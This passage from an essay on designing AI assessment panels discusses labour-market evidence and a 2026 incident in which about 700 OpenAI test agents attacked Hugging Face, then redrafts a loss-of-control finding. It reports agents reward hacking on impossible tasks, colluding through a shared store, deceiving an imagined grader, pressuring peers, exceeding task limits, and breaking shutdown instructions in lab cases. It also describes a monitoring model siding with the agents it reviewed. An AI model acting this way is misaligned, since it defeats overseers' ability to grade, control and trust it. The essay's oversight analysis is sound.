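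The American fall may also have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and the cuts would have affected young programmers first. The American researchers tried to exclude this explanation by comparing workers within the same firm, which helps but does not fully rule it out.

The panel also did not say which institution it thought had protected Danish workers. Strict job protection is very unlikely to be the one, because Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily by European standards. Wage agreements or retraining are more plausible, but the two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which of them mattered.

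Twenty-seven pages later, the panel wrote that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects, a caveat that belongs next to the finding. Bengio and colleagues had been more careful in February. They wrote that economists disagree about the size of future effects, and they described early evidence for two results that do not conflict: no change in overall employment, and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain exposed occupations.

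With the IPBES confidence terms and a stated reason, the passage could read:

> Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to less exposed occupations (*established but incomplete*). A Danish study of workers of all ages found almost no effect up to 2024. The reason for the difference is *unresolved: explanations differ*. The two countries' institutions, the ages and dates covered, and the choice of comparison group could each account for it. Researchers could apply the American method to Danish records to help decide between these explanations.

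Denmark keeps employment records on nearly its whole population, so researchers could probably make the proposed comparison within months.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, the day the first Global Dialogue ended in Geneva, OpenAI restarted a set of hacking tests that it had paused, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of them. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

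Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that this is unintentionally impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without breaking in. But they believed a grader would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the imagined grader, and some persuaded others to ruin their own results for the benefit of the group. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a sample of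 100 that joined at the peak, 97 showed interest in how the grading worked, though METR did not have time to check this classification in detail.

Sceptics and worried experts drew very different conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. She thinks it suits OpenAI to attribute intent to its models, because this shifts the blame and makes the product look powerful. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the system had not run amok. *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026) says the AI pursued the objective it was given.

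In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking with a language model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues against the suspicion that OpenAI was promoting itself, because any benefit from looking powerful would hardly outweigh the risk of owning a model that the company cannot control and that might attack other firms.

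METR's findings support part of each reading. They fit Khlaaf's account well, because the impossible tasks and the shared software store were engineering failures. Agents had already taken control of that store in June, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy before restarting the tests. The findings fit less well with Mogull's account, which he wrote five weeks before METR published. The instructions limited the agents to the specified weakness, but the agents went to great lengths to get around this limit. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. So the model did not do exactly what OpenAI asked, even if it pursued the high score that its training had probably rewarded.

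The investigation could not settle the dispute because METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out the questions the two sides disagree about most. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on the denominator. Over 90% of the agents that were active on the message board before the attack took part in it. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the total. The higher figure suggests that nearly any agent will join once others invite it, and the lower one suggests that most agents had no contact with the board. A worried expert could accurately quote the higher figure and a sceptic the lower one, so a panel should print both.

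### A redrafted finding on loss of control

The redraft below replaces the UN panel's July passage and uses IPBES terms with reasons. The minority statement and the reply are invented.

> AI agents have broken the limits their developers set. Experts disagree about why, and about whether more capable agents could escape human control permanently.
>
> 1. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and no person directed the steps (*well established*).
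> 2. Most of these agents were trying to find out how their work would be graded (*established but incomplete: one investigation, which relied heavily on an AI model to read the records*).
> 3. The main cause was the way OpenAI had trained the agents, and they would also have cheated on a well-designed test (*unresolved: explanations differ; a controlled rerun would help to decide*).
> 4. Agents break limits more often as companies give them more freedom to act (*inconclusive: few known incidents come with a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong*).
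> 5. More capable agents could escape human control permanently, with catastrophic results (*inconclusive: standards of evidence differ; the two sides agree on no test short of the event itself*).
>
> There are three main explanations for the attack, and more than one may be right. If training taught the agents to pursue a high score by any means, they should also cheat on solvable tasks whenever cheating is easier. If they attacked because their tasks were impossible, agents with solvable tasks should mostly keep to the rules. If they were following one another, agents working alone should rarely go as far.
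>
> OpenAI could test this by running the same model in a sealed copy of the system, with solvable and impossible tasks, and with and without a message board. It has deactivated the model that carried out most of the attack, so the test depends on the company's consent. The result would bear on the third statement but hardly on the fifth.
>
> No reliable estimate exists for the fifth statement. On a related question, experts surveyed in 2026 gave a median chance of 2% that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In a 2023 study, eleven specialists chosen for their concern put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and eleven participants chosen for their scepticism put it at 0.12%.
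>
> **Minority statement.** Two of the 40 members, named below, would label the third statement *established but incomplete*, because the agents knew the rules of their task and broke them, and agents at other companies have also escaped their limits in order to cheat. The two members would change their minds if the same model kept to the rules in several hundred solvable tasks where it could have cheated unnoticed. One of them receives research funding from a donor concerned about extinction.
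>
> **Reply.** Other companies also give their models flawed tasks and imperfect security, so similar conduct elsewhere fits every explanation. No outside researcher has examined how OpenAI trained this model.

The first statement gets the strongest label because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. OpenAI's and METR's reports do not count as two further independent sources, because METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that METR's work informed its analysis.

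The fourth statement is close to what the UN panel wrote in July, but it gets one of the weakest labels because it is about how often agents break limits, which has to be counted. It is true almost by definition that an agent that can do more can also do more harm, but that only concerns how much damage an agent could do. The UK AI Security Institute's exercise with Claude Mythos 5 produced one such count. A panel with several, for agents with more and less freedom, could upgrade the label.

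The estimates do not match the fifth statement exactly, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without any loss of control, for instance if terrorists used AI to make a weapon. Humans could also lose control permanently and survive. The redraft uses the word "related" for this reason. A panel that wanted better numbers would have to commission a survey on the statement itself.

The full version is several times as long as the passage it replaces. In a summary for policymakers, the panel could include only the opening sentences, the five labelled statements and one sentence on the minority view, and leave the rest in the chapter. It should keep the labels, because without them the five statements look equally certain.

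### Where the environmental models fail

Many proposals for an AI panel started from the climate panel, the IPCC. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and others called for an International Panel on AI Safety inspired by it. In August 2024 researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommended that the UN assess AI's broad effects while an independent body continued to study the risks of advanced systems. That is roughly the present arrangement. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN panel to the IPCC, and calls the panel a mechanism for reaching consensus. That description is unfortunate because it makes a report that records disagreement sound like a failure.

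The comparison has practical limits as well, and they apply to the ozone panels and IPBES as much as to the IPCC.

#### Companies hold the evidence

Scientists could discover unreported CFC-11 production without asking the producer, because the gas escapes into air that anyone with the right instrument can sample. Much of the evidence about AI agents, however, exists only on a company's own computers. The July attack became public through another company, Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July, about five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible, according to Lawfare. If an incident stays inside one company, there is no outside witness to report it.

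The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recognised the problem in its preliminary report. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that done for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Investigators would examine what drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced it, which METR could not do at OpenAI in August.

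Voluntary access has further weaknesses. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could not run the main model. It wrote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its judgement calls. In OpenAI's favour, it invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much fuller set of records. METR stated that, apart from the redactions its report describes, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Even so, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted on the day of publication that the company had still left some matters undisclosed.

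In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that after incidents above a set severity, the law should force companies to submit to outside investigation, with the kind of access that American transport-safety investigators have after a crash. Only governments can require this, but a panel can state the conditions of access next to any finding that depends on company evidence, including who chose the questions, who selected the data and who could remove text.

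#### Many of the experts work for the companies

The ozone technology panel also needed people from industry, who knew which substitutes worked, but scientists outside the industry could measure the ozone layer. In AI, company staff often know the most about the hazard. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

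Publishing members' interests and keeping members out of decisions about their own employers would address part of this. The UN panel's preliminary report lists its members by country but not by employer, which is easy to fix. The press release describes them as serving independently of any company. This refers to their role on the panel, but readers could easily take it to mean that no member works for a company.

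Confidentiality agreements make some disagreements harder to record. A panel member may know from her work that a draft finding is wrong but have a contract that forbids her to explain why. The panel could let her abstain and record that she did so because of information she cannot share. Readers would then know that relevant evidence exists, but not whether it supports the finding. Some employers would object even to that, and the panel cannot overrule them.

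#### The systems change between editions

Each ozone assessment can build on the last because CFC-11 behaves today as it did in 1987, but AI findings go out of date much faster. The UN panel's July report illustrated loss of control with laboratory cases of systems that broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and within two weeks agents had attacked a real company. The panel also cited a test in which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on longer ones, and it warned that newer systems would probably do better.

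More frequent reports would help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended that each of the panel's working groups publish a report and an update six months later, with special reports on urgent topics. It suggested releasing these as preliminary drafts as soon as the working group approves them. The Safety Report already does something similar, with two shorter updates published in the autumn of 2025, between its editions.

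Faster publication leaves less time for review, and early accounts can be wrong. In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. By late August, METR had concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the grading. A brief that labelled the first account "well established" would have needed a correction within five weeks.

A panel can reduce the damage by giving each finding a date, the models it covers and an event that would trigger a review. For the second statement in the redraft, that event could be another published investigation with access to the main model. The finding would then lapse or change for a stated reason, and governments would not have to guess whether it still holds.

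#### Nobody agrees on what to measure

Ozone scientists measure the thickness of the ozone layer in a standard unit, but no such unit exists for the risk of losing control of AI. AI models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, and they may have seen the answers to others in training.

IPBES is a better guide than the ozone panels because biodiversity, like AI risk, has no single unit of measurement. IPBES reports several indicators, such as the number of threatened species and the condition of habitats, and explains what each one leaves out. An AI panel could do the same with the number of broken instructions per thousand runs, the length of tasks that agents can complete alone, and the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch. It would first have to persuade companies to count incidents in the same way, since the Hugging Face attack can count as one incident or 700,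 depending on the definition.

An AI model may also recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Indicators cannot solve this problem, which has no counterpart in the environmental assessments. Even interpreting records is uncertain. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the material, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected any.

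Using a different company's model and having people check a random sample by hand would reduce this particular risk. The general problem has no remedy yet. A panel can report how agents behaved where people watched them, but should add that nobody knows how well this predicts their behavior elsewhere.
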